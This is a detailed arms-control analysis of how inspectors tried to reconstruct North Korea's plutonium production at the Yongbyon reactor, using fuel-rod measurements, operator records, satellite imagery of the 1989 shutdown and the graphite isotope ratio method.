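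### Measurements without positions

In May 1994, North Korea proposed that inspectors sample the rods in the storage pond. The IAEA replied that "future measurements would be meaningless" unless it knew which part of the core a rod had come from.

Measuring every rod in the pond in late 1994 could have revealed something about the reactor's past even if inspectors did not know where any of the rods had been. They would have learned how much plutonium the discharged fuel contained, which Albright could estimate only to within about 30 percent. They could also have sorted the rods by apparent irradiation time. In the example, an untouched first core would give a single cluster at 7.5 years, and a partial replacement would give two, at 7.5 and five years. A full replacement would give a single cluster at five years, which inspectors could recognize if they knew roughly how the reactor's power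 had changed since 1989.

North Korea already had an explanation for rods that looked too young. An edge rod on the weak side of a lopsided core might have gained only 20 before 1989 instead of 100. Its total would then be 220 and its apparent irradiation time 5.5 years, very close to the figure for a replacement rod. A real core would contain many intermediate cases, so the clusters would overlap. Inspectors who knew the rods' positions could check whether the young-looking ones all came from one side. Without positions, they would have had to accept North Korea's explanation on trust or reject it without proof. The agency had to reach a finding that did not rest on the operator's word, which makes its refusal easier to defend than the wording it used.

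The whole pond also had to be surveyed soon, and it was not. From April 1996 a US-funded team packed the corroding rods into steel cans. The team had to handle all 8,017 of them, so this was the obvious time to measure them, and about a sixth of the cerium-144 remained when the work began. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Moon, 2003), a study published by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reports that the IAEA asked to take detailed gamma spectra of individual rods during the canning and that North Korea refused. Inspectors made only a basic gamma check. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, the measurements were qualitative and confirmed that the rods were irradiated fuel. North Korea did not let inspectors measure how much plutonium the rods contained.

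By 2001, when May and colleagues at Stanford and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory assessed what could still be done, almost all the cerium-144 had decayed. They wrote that the information about each rod's place in the core was lost, and that sampling rods from key locations could have allowed "a more accurate reconstruction" of how much plutonium the reactor had made and when. They still considered it important to measure the rods and compare the results with calculations of how isotopes build up during irradiation. Inspectors could estimate the plutonium-240 from the neutron rate, and use that to estimate plutonium production. They thought it would be difficult to work out the reactor's operating history accurately from this alone, but that the operators' log books or gamma measurements on the structure of the empty reactor might help.

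This judgement seems right for neutron measurements, which do not show when a rod was irradiated. A laboratory could have learned somewhat more by dissolving pieces of the rods and measuring the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241, which the IAEA had used to date the dust from the reprocessing plant. That ratio also depends on when a rod was irradiated. But most of the plutonium-241 in a rod forms towards the end of its time in the reactor, so with steady operation, the average age of the plutonium-241 in an eight-year rod would exceed that in a five-year rod by less than a year. The difference persists while the rods are in storage, but it is small enough that an uneven power history could hide it.

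The IAEA soon stopped treating later measurements as meaningless. Moon's list of the issues the agency still wanted to settle begins with measuring all 8,017 rods to calculate their plutonium and determine whether they were the first core. The agency was also looking for ways to make up for the missing positions. GAO reports that the agency was studying how to combine different kinds of evidence, including certain rods discharged before 1994, to reconstruct the reactor's operating history.

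These early rods were probably among the damaged ones. According to May and colleagues, North Korea said it had removed about 100, reprocessed 86 and left the others in the pond because they were too badly damaged to move. Such rods could be valuable because a rod stops gaining burn-up on the day it leaves the reactor. If inspectors could establish when the operators had removed a rod and from which position, its burn-up would show how hard the reactor had run up to then, which measurements on the 1994 fuel cannot show. But the operators were again the only source for the date and the position. The agency had also warned in September 1995 that postponing the measurements for several years would limit their accuracy, and by 1998 GAO considered the situation "far worse".

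In May 2001 the IAEA asked to inspect some of the canned rods as an initial step. North Korea did not agree, although it let a team visit a laboratory elsewhere at Yongbyon. In April 2003, after expelling the inspectors, it said it had reprocessed the rods. If so, it is no longer possible to survey them, even without knowing their original positions in the reactor.

### What a perfect measurement would have left open

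If North Korea had agreed to everything in 1994 and the measurements had shown beyond doubt that the fuel was the first core, the reactor could have supplied only the plutonium in the hundred or so damaged rods, less than 200 grams at the burn-up Albright assumes. That would have removed the main reason to suspect that North Korea had enough for a bomb, but it would not have explained why the reprocessing plant contained dust from three separate campaigns.

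Measurements on rods from the 5 MWe reactor also could not have shown whether North Korea had produced plutonium in its older, Soviet-supplied research reactor. May and colleagues describe how the operators could have placed pieces of natural uranium in that reactor's core and extracted the plutonium afterwards. They estimate that this could have produced at most about four kilograms in total, a considerable amount.

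If the measurements had instead shown a replacement, inspectors would have known roughly how much plutonium had left the reactor, but not how much North Korea had separated. Albright assumes that the plant lost 10 percent in processing, which reduces his estimate of seven to 14 kilograms to six to 13. North Korea reported losing about 40 grams out of 130, or 30 percent, in its one declared campaign. A loss of 30 percent would reduce the 14 kilograms to about ten. The measurements also could not have shown whether the plutonium was in a weapon, in storage or still in unreprocessed fuel.

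Even if inspectors had also had access to the reprocessing waste, they might not have been able to determine exactly how much plutonium North Korea had separated. May and colleagues imagine that the waste points to eight kilograms of separated plutonium and that North Korea, having changed its declaration, presents six. Inspectors might never fully account for the other two kilograms, even if North Korea opened many of the facilities at Yongbyon and let them interview the workers. May and colleagues suggest that getting within about 25 percent of the amount inferred from the waste would be a realistic aim, and that the IAEA might accept a gap of that size from a state that had cooperated fully.

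## North Korea's offer to reconstruct rod positions from its own records

North Korea argued that the IAEA did not have to pick out rods during the unloading, because anyone could work out afterwards where each rod had been. Its officials explained the method during the talks of May 1994, and the IAEA team asked for it in writing. The North Koreans handed over a short paper on 27 May, the last day of the talks, and the IAEA later circulated it to its member states.

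### How the method worked

The refuelling machine emptied the core one group of channels at a time. Operators put the forty rods from four channels into one basket and stored it at a set place in the pond. They recorded the basket's number, its place in the pond and the channels its rods came from. With about 800 channels in use, the whole core would have filled about 200 baskets.

These records narrow a rod's origin to four channels, or forty possible places. To narrow it further, North Korea proposed taking a gamma reading near the top and bottom of every rod and calculating how the neutron flux had varied along the channels. Rods in the middle of a channel receive more neutrons than rods at its ends, so matching the readings to the calculated flux would indicate each rod's place. This would have required more than 15,000 readings, and North Korea admitted that it meant more work than the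 IAEA's plan to measure only a few hundred rods.

The paper does not explain why each rod needed two readings. The likely reason is that rods at equal distances from the top and bottom of a channel, such as the second from each end, receive about the same exposure, so a single reading cannot distinguish them. But the upper rod receives more neutrons at its lower end, and the lower rod at its upper end. Two readings can therefore distinguish them if whoever measures the rod knows which end was up.

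### North Korea's case

North Korea held that its unique status ruled out selecting rods, so it offered its own method to keep later measurement possible. Once that status ended, the IAEA could measure whichever rods it liked. The foreign ministry said on 1 June, in a statement the IAEA circulated, that the method could reproduce "the channel and order of any fuel rod".

North Korean officials said the method could be trusted because experiments in dry and wet conditions had proved it and because IAEA inspectors confirmed the operators' records every day. The second claim comes from the atomic energy department's letter to Blix, which the ambassador also sent to the Security Council (Pak (1994), in *Letter Dated 6 June 1994 from the Permanent Representative*).

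North Korea also said that the IAEA team had accepted that the method was feasible in theory, and that the United States had found North Korea's promise to preserve later measurements encouraging. The claim about the United States is plausible because a US official told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that North Korea had to either stop unloading or agree with the IAEA on how to store the removed rods so that the agency could analyse them.

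In its letter of 6 June, North Korea also complained that the IAEA had dismissed measurements on the core in February 1993 and now called them indispensable. But the agency had asked for both the rods and the waste sites in 1993, so it could refuse to accept the rods as a substitute for the sites and still need the rods.

### The IAEA's answer

In June, Blix objected that inspectors could not verify the operators' records and that nobody could reconstruct the core's layout. In his September report to the IAEA's member states, he also called the proposal "not viable" because it would not have shown whether the fuel was the first core or whether North Korea had diverted material in earlier years.

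North Korea had asked for a "scientific and technical" reply, and its complaint on this point has some merit, because the September report gives the agency's conclusion but no supporting analysis. The core's dimensions and the invented burn-up figures from the earlier example are enough for a rough independent test, although neither side published one.

### What the basket records could show

May and colleagues give the core's diameter as 6.4 metres, so its 812 channels were spaced about 20 centimetres apart. If the four channels in a group were neighbours, as the word "group" suggests, the basket records place each rod within a square about 40 centimetres across.

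That is quite precise for the IAEA's question. In the earlier example, burn-up falls by about 40 megawatt-days per tonne from one channel to the next, moving outward from the centre. Replacing the fuel in 1989 would have lowered burn-up halfway out by 200 megawatt-days per tonne. Inspectors could have averaged the readings from each basket and drawn a map of the core in about 200 squares. They would not have needed to know how high any rod had sat in its channel, because each basket held the complete contents of its channels. If the operators had replaced the inner part of the core, the map would have shown a jump in burn-up at the boundary.

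The map would have been less useful if the operators had replaced scattered single channels. Replacing one channel in a group of four would lower the basket's average only from 600 to 550, a drop that is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. But scattered replacements would also have yielded less plutonium. So if the basket records were true, Blix's statement that nobody could reconstruct the core's layout seems too strong.

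### Whether the method was circular

Working out a rod's place within its group is harder because it depends on the calculated neutron flux. To calculate the flux, analysts need to know the reactor's power and the positions of its control rods over the years, and North Korea's account of both was in dispute. Inspectors can use a rod's reading to test that account only if they know where the rod was without relying on the account itself.

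Suppose that burn-up along a six-metre channel follows a cosine curve, with 600 in the middle and zero half a metre beyond each end. A rod loaded in 1989 has two-thirds of the burn-up of a rod in the same place since 1986. The two ends of each rod would then have roughly these values:

| Rod's place in the channel | In place since 1986: inner and outer end | Loaded in 1989: inner and outer end | Inner end divided by outer |
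|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the middle | 600 and 580 | 400 and 385 | 1.04 |
| Second from the middle | 580 and 515 | 385 and 345 | 1.12 |
| Third from the middle | 515 and 415 | 345 and 275 | 1.24 |
| Fourth from the middle | 415 and 285 | 275 and 190 | 1.46 |
| Top or bottom | 285 and 135 | 190 and 90 | 2.1 |

A replacement rod from next to the middle averages about 390. Analysts who assumed that every rod had been in the reactor since 1986 would match it most closely to the fourth place from the middle, where old rods average 350. They would put the rod almost two metres from its real position and miss the sign that it was a replacement.

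The ratio between the two ends partly solves this problem because it depends on the rod's height in the channel and hardly at all on how long the rod was in the reactor. A rod that averages 390 and has nearly equal ends must have come from near the middle, and its burn-up is too low for a rod loaded there in 1986. North Korea's paper says only that analysts would use the "value" of the readings, so it is unclear whether this included the ratio. Control rods hanging partway into the core would also distort the ratio in nearby channels, and North Korea was already using control rods to explain uneven burn-up.

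If the operators had replaced all four channels in a group, every reading in the basket would be a third lower, but the rods would still sort into the right order. Analysts would then have to decide whether the fuel was newer or had sat in a low-power part of the core. They could check for a sharp change in readings between that basket and baskets from neighbouring channels, using only the record of which channels each basket came from.

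North Korea's experiments do not establish whether the method is reliable. The paper gives no details or error rates for them. Even if the method put rods from known positions back in the right order, that would show only that it works when the assumed operating history is correct.

### How far inspectors could trust the operators' records

The most useful part of the offer was therefore the link between baskets and channels, but the operators recorded this link themselves and could have falsified it to hide a replacement. In the earlier example of a replaced inner core, burn-up jumps from 400 back to 600 at the boundary. By exchanging the baskets' channel numbers, the operators could have turned this jump into a smooth slope from 600 to 300, the pattern a first core would show if the reactor had run less. For a few years, measurements of the short-lived isotope cerium-144 would have exposed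 the exchange, because the newer rods would still have looked younger. But North Korea set no date for the measurements.

Falsifying the records in front of inspectors would have been much harder. Inspectors could have compared the operators' log with pictures from the cameras in the reactor hall, if those pictures were clear and frequent enough to show which channel the machine was emptying. The IAEA's September report does not mention the daily confirmations that North Korea described. If they took place, "unverifiable" was too broad a term for baskets that the operators filled while inspectors watched.

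North Korea's claims about its records also grew. The paper of 27 May lists basket numbers, channels and pond positions, and leaves the order of the rods to be worked out from measurements. By 6 June, North Korea said its operators were recording the order as well. Such a record helps only if someone can later identify each rod, and the paper mentions identification numbers for baskets but not for rods. Alvarez (2003), a US official who visited Yongbyon in November 1994, saw rods "not so neatly tumbled" into their baskets. That arrangement is unlikely to have preserved the order in which they left the core.

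Alvarez also describes about 700 damaged rods in a dry pit near the reactor, whereas North Korea had spoken of about 100. He was writing nearly nine years later, and his figure may be wrong. Adding the 7,700 rods he says were in the pond gives a total of 8,400, more than the 8,017 that the US-funded team later packed into cans. If he was right about the pit, the basket records left out several hundred rods that the operators had removed before 1994.

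In July 1994 North Korea refused to let inspectors audit the reactor's accounting and operating records or the documents supporting them, so they could not check the records on which the offer depended. The refusal does not prove that the offer was insincere in May, because by July the IAEA had rejected the method and suspended its aid to North Korea, and North Korea had left the agency.

### The rods removed before the talks

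Almost half the fuel was already in the pond when North Korea handed over its paper, and North Korea's statements conflict on how the operators had handled those rods. On 28 May the foreign ministry said the talks had "supplemented and perfected" the method and the operators had immediately applied the revised version, which implies they had done something different before. On 2 June, in a telex the IAEA circulated, North Korea presented loading fuel from four channels into each basket as a response to the agency's requirements. Four days later it said the whole unloading had followed that scheme.

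The records for rods removed before 18 May are the weakest, because no inspectors were at the reactor to confirm them. If the unloading went at an even pace up to the talks, these records cover about 1,500 to 2,300 rods, or 20 to 30 percent of the core. Inspectors might have checked some of them later against the cameras and the rod counter. Albright's account of usual practice suggests that any fuel replaced in 1989 would have been the most irradiated fuel, near the centre. If so, and if the operators also began at the centre in 1994, the weakest records would cover the channels that mattered most.

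Fischer writes that North Korea discharged the fuel in an "unstructured" way that made historical analysis "virtually impossible". That description is hard to reconcile with numbered baskets filled group by group, unless he means that the order did not suit the IAEA's sampling plan. Basket records made in front of inspectors, with an IAEA seal on each basket, would have been a useful second best for the fuel still in the core on 27 May. The agency would have had to rely much more on the operators' own account for the fuel already in the pond.

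### What happened to the rods

The offer also assumed that the rods would still be fit to measure when North Korea's unique status ended. Their magnesium-alloy cladding was already corroding in 1994. Albright (1994), in *North Korea's Corroding Fuel*, warned that North Korea might cite the danger of corrosion to justify reprocessing the rods, although available techniques could extend safe storage by months or even years. When Alvarez saw the pond that November, algae covered the surface and corroded cladding clouded the water. The filters had broken down, and the operators had added lye to slow the corrosion, which risked making pinholes in the cladding.

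*Getting Back to Go* (Wolfsthal, 2003) reports that much of the cladding and some of the uranium had broken loose by the time the US-funded team began packing the rods into cans in 1996. This made North Korea's method less reliable. Nobody could match the loose material to a particular rod, and corroding fuel can lose caesium to the water, which lowers its gamma readings.

Workers brushed and rinsed each rod, then sealed the rods in about 400 steel cans, roughly 20 to a can. Alvarez says they finished by October 1997. But GAO reported in July 1998 that about 95 percent of the fuel was in cans by the end of January 1998, and it expected the rest to follow by spring. GAO's dates are more likely to be right because it was writing at the time.

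The canning may also have broken the link between the rods and their channels. Wolfsthal mentions records of how many rods went into each numbered can, but no records of which baskets the rods came from. A basket of forty would have filled two cans, so the team could easily have kept the groups together. If it did not, and nobody recorded the baskets, the most useful part of North Korea's method was lost during the canning.

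North Korea refused to allow detailed measurements during the canning, calling them premature. In 1996 it told the agency that verification of its past would have to wait until a significant portion of the light-water reactor project was complete. The Agreed Framework allowed this delay, but the delay left no fixed date for the later measurements North Korea had promised in 1994. The framework collapsed before the project reached that stage.

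In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly developing uranium enrichment, and in November it suspended the fuel oil deliveries it had promised under the framework. North Korea responded in December by removing the IAEA's seals and cameras at Yongbyon. By 26 December it had moved about 1,000 fresh fuel rods to the reactor, and only two inspectors remained in the country, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002). The inspectors left on 31 December.

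Wolfsthal estimated in January 2003 that North Korea could empty the cans in 40 to 50 days if all four canning stations worked, or in up to 200 days if they did not. At talks in Beijing in April, North Korea claimed to be reprocessing the fuel. US officials doubted the claim at first, and one told the New York Times in early May that they thought it was a bluff.

Reprocessing would destroy the rods as evidence, but they had already lost much of their value as evidence when the inspectors left. The canning team had weighed the rods but had no detailed radiation profile of any of them. Wolfsthal points out that even if inspectors had later found every can full, they could not have shown rod by rod that it was the same fuel. In 2008 North Korea gave the United States operating records for the reactor, too late for anyone to compare them with the rods.

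## Evidence from satellites and the 1989 shutdown

North Korea controlled the fuel rods and the operators' records, but it could not stop foreign satellites from photographing Yongbyon. In April 1984, while the reactor was still under construction, the CIA recognised that it could make plutonium for weapons. According to *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019), a retired CIA analyst's account, US intelligence was the only source of information on what was happening there from then until inspectors arrived in 1992.

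### What a steam plume shows

A cooling tower removed the heat that the reactor's turbines could not use. Steam usually rose from the tower while the reactor ran, so analysts could check from a photograph whether the reactor was on. North Korea destroyed the tower in June 2008 and later switched to cooling the reactor with river water. Analysts now look for hot water entering the river and steam from the turbine building.

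The best public example is from 2005. *The North Korean Plutonium Stock Mid-2006* (Albright and Brannan, 2006) includes satellite images that show a plume on 7 January, none on 7 April or 10 June, and a plume again on 11 September. The reactor had clearly stopped, but based on these four images alone, the shutdown could have lasted from 64 to 247 days. With one clear image a week, the uncertainty would have been about two weeks.

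A plume is much weaker evidence of power, because its size also depends on the weather. Americans who visited in January 2004 saw steam and a control-room display that confirmed the reactor was running. But they could not tell how it had run over the previous year, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, a report for the US Congress (Nikitin, 2011).

Early estimates of the reactor's output varied widely. The Wisconsin Project's *Pursuing the Bomb in North Korea*, apparently from 1992, reported that US intelligence had seen nearly continuous operation at high power since 1987. It put the reactor's plutonium production at 30 to 40 kilograms, enough for six to eight bombs at five kilograms each. By 1994, US officials were telling Albright that the reactor had had problems in its first few years and reached 20 to 30 megawatts only by 1990 or 1991. One said that the intelligence agencies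 did not know the reactor's early output precisely. The later account fits better with the low burn-up that the IAEA inferred from its samples.

A reliable power history could have made up for much of the evidence inspectors lost when they could no longer tell where each rod had been. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) plots two histories of the reactor, one with the first core still in place and one with a full replacement in 1989, that end at the same burn-up in 1994. To reach an average of 600 megawatt-days per tonne, a second core would have needed an average output of about 16 megawatts over the five years after 1989, including time shut down. A first core that had already reached 200 to 300 megawatt-days per tonne by 1989 would have needed only 8 to 11 megawatts. Inspectors could have measured the average burn-up in the storage pond without knowing the rods' original positions,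 so they still needed only the average output, to within about 20 percent. The officials' figure of 20 to 30 megawatts is not that average, because it covers only the time the reactor was running.

Satellites were even worse at detecting reprocessing. In February 1992 a US intelligence report said that North Korea could be preparing to operate its reprocessing complex, but by North Korea's own account, the plant had already separated plutonium in 1990. That no outsider saw a large reprocessing campaign is therefore poor evidence that there was none.

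Analysts could also infer too much from an image. In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency identified an underground complex at Kumchang-ri as a copy of the Yongbyon plutonium facilities. American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant. Froscher thinks the agency's conviction that North Korea would cheat on any agreement probably contributed to the mistake.

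### From days to kilograms

The public learned about the 1989 shutdown on 7 December 1993, when the US defence secretary, Les Aspin, said in a television interview that it had lasted 100 days. A US official told Albright in June 1994 that this was only an order-of-magnitude figure and that the real length was closer to 70 days. Albright used the 70-day figure to estimate how much fuel the operators could have replaced.

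He had no data on North Korea's refuelling machine in 1989, so he took the unloading rate from Calder Hall, the British station with similar reactors. Each reactor there had two machines for discharging fuel and two for loading it, and refuelling took six weeks. This works out at about 120 rods a day for each discharging machine. The Yongbyon rods are half as long, so a machine working at the same pace would remove 0.75 tonnes a day and take about 65 days to empty the 48-tonne core.

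The operators also had to load fresh fuel. Albright assumed that a single machine did both jobs and that loading took 50 to 100 percent as long as unloading. A complete change of fuel would then take 100 to 130 days, and in 70 days the operators could have changed half to two-thirds of the core. With two machines, they might have changed all of it. Albright therefore estimated that they removed 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel.

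He estimated the plutonium content from the IAEA's samples from the reprocessing plant, which pointed to a burn-up of 300 to 330 and thus to about 0.285 kilograms of plutonium per tonne. This gives seven kilograms for 25 tonnes and 14 kilograms for 50.

His lower bound assumes that North Korea's declaration was true. The declared rods contained about 0.13 kilograms of plutonium, of which the plant recovered about 0.09 kilograms.

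The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The cases for one machine over 100 days and for a lower burn-up apply Albright's figures to combinations he did not list.

| Case | Uranium removed | Plutonium in it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared rods only | 0.45 tonnes | 0.13 kg |
| One machine, 70 days | 24–32 tonnes | 7–9 kg |
| One machine, 100 days | 37–48 tonnes | 10–14 kg |
| Two machines, 70 days | 48–50 tonnes | 14 kg |
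| Two machines, 70 days, average burn-up of 200 | 48–50 tonnes | 10 kg |

The result depends most on whether the operators replaced any fuel beyond the declared rods, which changes it by a factor of more than 50. If they did, the number of machines has the largest effect and can double the amount. The spread in the sampled burn-up changes the result by only about 10 percent.

The upper figure also depends on how well the reactor ran before the shutdown. For the whole core to average 300 or more by 1989, the reactor must have run at 25 megawatts for about 55 percent of the time since 1986. A US official told Albright that if the operators had removed only the more irradiated half, the core as a whole would have averaged 200. The less irradiated half would have averaged about 85. A textbook calculation for a plain cylindrical core gives almost the same ratio between the halves. Albright considers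 an average of 200 consistent with what was known about the reactor's early years. In that case the entire core held only about ten kilograms in 1989, so even replacing all of it could not have yielded 14.

### What the 1994 unloading revealed about 1989

The unloading of May and June 1994 destroyed evidence but also showed how fast the operators could work. Albright writes that two machines removed almost all the fuel in less than a month. His notes give a slightly longer period, from about 10 May to 15 June, with a few stuck rods taking several more days. If unloading took 28 to 36 days and loading took between half as long and just as long, replacing all the fuel would take 42 to 72 days. A full replacement in 70 days was therefore possible with the equipment used in 1994.

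North Korea probably used different equipment in 1989 than in 1994, because the new machine arrived only weeks before the 1994 unloading. Albright calls the number of machines in 1989 the most important missing information, and he gives no evidence of a second one. The case for a full replacement is therefore weak, and seven to nine kilograms of plutonium is a better estimate than 14 of what a large diversion could have involved.

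Such a diversion could have involved less than seven kilograms. Half the 1994 rate is 107 to 138 rods a day, close to the Calder Hall figure, but US officials described the new machine as faster, so the old one probably handled fewer than half the rods. If it handled only 80 a day, it could have replaced between a third and a half of the core in 70 days, and that part held about five to seven kilograms.

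All these figures describe only what the operators had time to do, and a long shutdown can have other causes. According to *Yongbyon (Nyongbyon)*, a page on GlobalSecurity.org, North Korea told the IAEA that it had removed 86 rods in 1989 to check their condition and test its calculations of the neutron flux. Removing 86 rods at the Calder Hall rate would take less than a day, so it doesn't explain a 70-day shutdown. Repairs might explain it, since the reactor had known early problems.

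Later shutdowns of similar length support both readings. In 2014, when the reactor had been off for ten weeks, 38 North's satellite image analysis *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (2014) suggested that the operators might have removed a limited number of rods, possibly failed ones. That is close to North Korea's own account of 1989. The reactor stopped again in August 2024, probably for refuelling, and started a new operating cycle in mid-October, according to IAEA findings in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025). That stop lasted between six and eleven weeks, but as in 2014, satellites could not show how many rods were removed.

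### Whether the reactor had to stop

The estimate treats the length of the shutdown as a limit on how much fuel the operators could remove. That limit applies only if they had to stop the reactor to reach the fuel, as Albright says but May and colleagues do not. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* could reconcile the two accounts, since it says that reactors of this type can in principle be refueled while running, but that North Korea seems not to have mastered the technique at the time.

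If North Korea had mastered refuelling the reactor while it was running, the 70-day limit would not apply, and only the reactor's total plutonium production would limit the estimate. Operators who exchanged 100 rods a week would replace 32 tonnes of fuel in a year without interrupting the steam plume. At the sampled burn-up, that fuel would contain about nine kilograms of plutonium.

An intermediate possibility is that the operators also removed fuel in 1990 and 1991. The GlobalSecurity.org page reports that the reactor ran at low power for about 30 days in 1990 and 50 days in 1991, which made removing fuel technically possible, although some US experts thought it unlikely. The years match two of the three reprocessing campaigns that the IAEA inferred from dust, but this is only weak evidence that they did, because the plant could just as well have processed fuel from 1989 in several batches.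 If the operators did use those periods, they had 150 days to handle fuel instead of 70.

Some foreign estimates were far above Albright's range. The Nautilus Institute's *NDRC Nuclear Notebook* lists South Korean, Japanese and Russian estimates of up to 24 kilograms of plutonium, compared with six to eight from the US State Department and eight to nine from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. At its practical limit of about 6.6 kilograms a year, the reactor would need more than three and a half years to produce 24 kilograms. Because the reactor had started poorly, its core could hardly have held that much by 1989, so the highest estimates also require fuel to have been removed later. The lower US figures are close to the amount of plutonium in the fuel that one machine could have exchanged in 70 days.

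### How a worst case became "one or two weapons"

In November 1993, US intelligence reportedly estimated a "better than even chance" that North Korea had already produced one or two nuclear weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. Three officials who worked on North Korea policy later wrote that nobody could have known this and described the estimate as "precision without accuracy". Aspin was more cautious the following month, saying that North Korea might have enough plutonium for a bomb, "maybe a bomb and a half at the outside".

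After the CIA's assessment leaked in 1993, many other analysts announced similar figures. Albright warned that these might be too high, because nobody wanted to underestimate how much plutonium North Korea had. He concluded that it might have enough for one and perhaps two weapons.

The claim depends on three uncertain steps. The operators must have replaced much of the core, the plant must have separated the plutonium, and engineers must have built a working device. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on North Korea at the US Department of Energy, said in a panel discussion recorded in *Presentations by David Albright* (2000) that the claim of one or two weapons rested on the premise that North Korea had emptied the reactor earlier.

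By late 2002, US officials had largely dropped the qualifications. The CIA said the United States had assessed since the early 1990s that North Korea "has one or possibly two weapons". In December, Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the North Koreans "have a couple of nuclear weapons and have had them for years". Inspectors had still not measured the rods in detail or sampled the suspected waste sites.

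In 2006, Albright and Brannan corrected the reported claim that there was a better-than-even chance North Korea had finished weapons. CIA officials told them that the estimate was about whether North Korea had separated eight to nine kilograms of plutonium, which would have come from the 5 MWe reactor. Albright and Brannan described the US figure of up to ten kilograms of separated plutonium as a "worst-case" estimate. It included one or two kilograms that some agencies attributed to the research reactor. Others, including the IAEA, thought the research reactor had made no more than a few hundred grams.

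They also questioned whether eight or nine kilograms would be enough for two weapons. If each weapon needs four kilograms and manufacturing loses 20 percent, engineers must start with five kilograms for the first weapon, which leaves one kilogram as scrap. Starting with nine kilograms and recovering all the scrap would leave exactly five for the second. With less plutonium, imperfect recovery or a design needing five kilograms, they could make only one weapon. Albright and Brannan concluded that two weapons were unlikely, and their estimated range for the plutonium separated before 1993 starts at zero.

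North Korea kept to its account even after it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. *North Korea's Plutonium Declaration* (Albright, Brannan and Shire, 2008) reports North Korea's statement that it had unloaded the core only twice, in 1994 and 2005. North Korea had also declared about 30 kilograms of separated plutonium. This was near the bottom of the paper's estimate of 28 to 50 kilograms, an estimate that allowed for an earlier unloading. One would expect a low declaration if there was no diversion in 1989, but also if North Korea was holding some plutonium back.

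The question was still open in 2025. Jung (2025) compares scenarios with different numbers of core discharges, using isotope ratios to judge which is more likely. The method can also average the plutonium estimates, weighted by the probability of each scenario. This average can mislead when the scenarios differ as much as they do here. If 0.1 and 10 kilograms are equally likely, the average is about 5 kilograms, which is wrong in either case.

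## Evidence left in the reactor's graphite, and monitoring by antineutrinos

Like the fuel rods, the graphite was physical evidence of the reactor's past. About 300 tonnes of it surround the fuel channels. The operators have changed the fuel several times but, as far as outsiders know, have never replaced the graphite. Neutrons from every fuel load since 1986, including any that North Korea removed in secret, have therefore passed through the same blocks.

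### How the graphite isotope ratio method works

In 1993, a year before the unloading, the American physicist Steve Fetter proposed estimating a reactor's past plutonium production from the changes that neutrons cause in its permanent parts. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed his idea into the graphite isotope ratio method.

Even reactor-grade graphite contains traces of other elements, such as boron. Natural boron is 19.9 percent boron-10 and 80.1 percent boron-11. Boron-10 readily absorbs neutrons and breaks up into lithium and helium, while boron-11 hardly absorbs any. The ratio of boron-11 to boron-10 therefore starts at about 4 and rises as long as the reactor runs:

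ratio = 4.0 × e^(σF)

F is the neutron exposure, or fluence, at that point in the graphite, and σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs neutrons. Inspectors don't need to know how much boron the graphite originally contained, because that amount cancels out of the ratio.

Inspectors would drill out small cylinders of graphite, about one centimetre wide and two long, at a few hundred points. They would measure the isotope ratio in each sample with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass. The ratio gives the neutron exposure at that point. From this exposure, a computer model of the reactor calculates how much plutonium the same neutron flux produced in the fuel nearby. Analysts would then fit a smooth three-dimensional map to these local values and add up the plutonium over the whole core.

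For the Yongbyon reactor, de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt (2021), in *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*, reduce the last steps to a formula for a first estimate:

lifetime plutonium (kg) ≈ 32.0 × ln(ratio) − 45.0

The starting ratio of 4 gives approximately zero, and a ratio of 44.9 gives 77 kilograms. By then, only about nine percent of the original boron-10 is left.

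Kang reports successful tests of the method on the American plutonium-production reactors at Hanford. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* gives an accuracy of between one and five percent at Trawsfynydd, a power station in Wales whose reactors belong to the same family as Yongbyon's. An operator would find this evidence hard to falsify without replacing the graphite.

### Two simulations of the Yongbyon reactor

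Researchers outside North Korea have had no graphite from Yongbyon to measure, so they have had to simulate the samples. Kang used ratios that a South Korean expert had calculated for 200 points in one quarter of the core, using a detailed simulation. In that simulation, the reactor ran until July 2007 and reached an average burn-up of 1,100 megawatt-days per tonne. Kang converted the ratios into amounts of plutonium with a simpler model of a single fuel channel and fitted a curve to the results. His total was 42.84 kilograms, 1.1 percent more than the 42.39 kilograms in the detailed simulation.

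That small difference supports the conversion and the curve fitting, but it includes no measurement error. The simulation assumed that the core was symmetrical and that all the control rods were out. If the early flux was lopsided, as North Korea said, inspectors could not reliably sample one quarter of the core and multiply by four. Sampling the whole core at the same density would take 800 samples.

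Kang also treated the burn-up as if one fuel load had stayed in the reactor throughout, but the operators unloaded the core in 1994 and 2005. Changing the fuel increases the total plutonium, because plutonium that leaves the reactor early cannot split or absorb more neutrons. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* gives plutonium contents for several burn-ups, and these imply that three separate loads with Kang's burn-ups would have produced about 49 kilograms, not 42. Part of the gap may come from the different computer codes, but Kang's conclusion that the method works without an operating history is still slightly too strong. Analysts need at least a rough idea of how often the operators changed the fuel, which was in dispute.

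De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt allowed for fuel changes. They modelled one fuel channel and its surrounding graphite as part of an endless lattice, which represents the core's average behaviour but not the differences between its centre and its edge. They had only approximate running dates for most of the reactor's history, so they calculated a lower bound assuming 20 megawatts and 70 percent of capacity, and an upper bound assuming 25 megawatts and 80 percent. They assumed a burn-up of 500 to 700 for the fuel unloaded in 1994.

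The main scenario, which assumes no secret discharge, gives a total of 77 ± 9.9 kilograms of plutonium by 2020. Subtracting losses in reprocessing and metalworking, and 22 kilograms for nuclear tests, leaves a stock of 40.4 ± 8.0 kilograms. In a second scenario, the operators also discharged a full core in 1989 at a burn-up of 185, which raises the stock to 45.7 ± 9.5 kilograms. The two ranges overlap from about 36 to 48 kilograms, so even if inspectors weighed the entire stock, a result in that interval would fit both histories.

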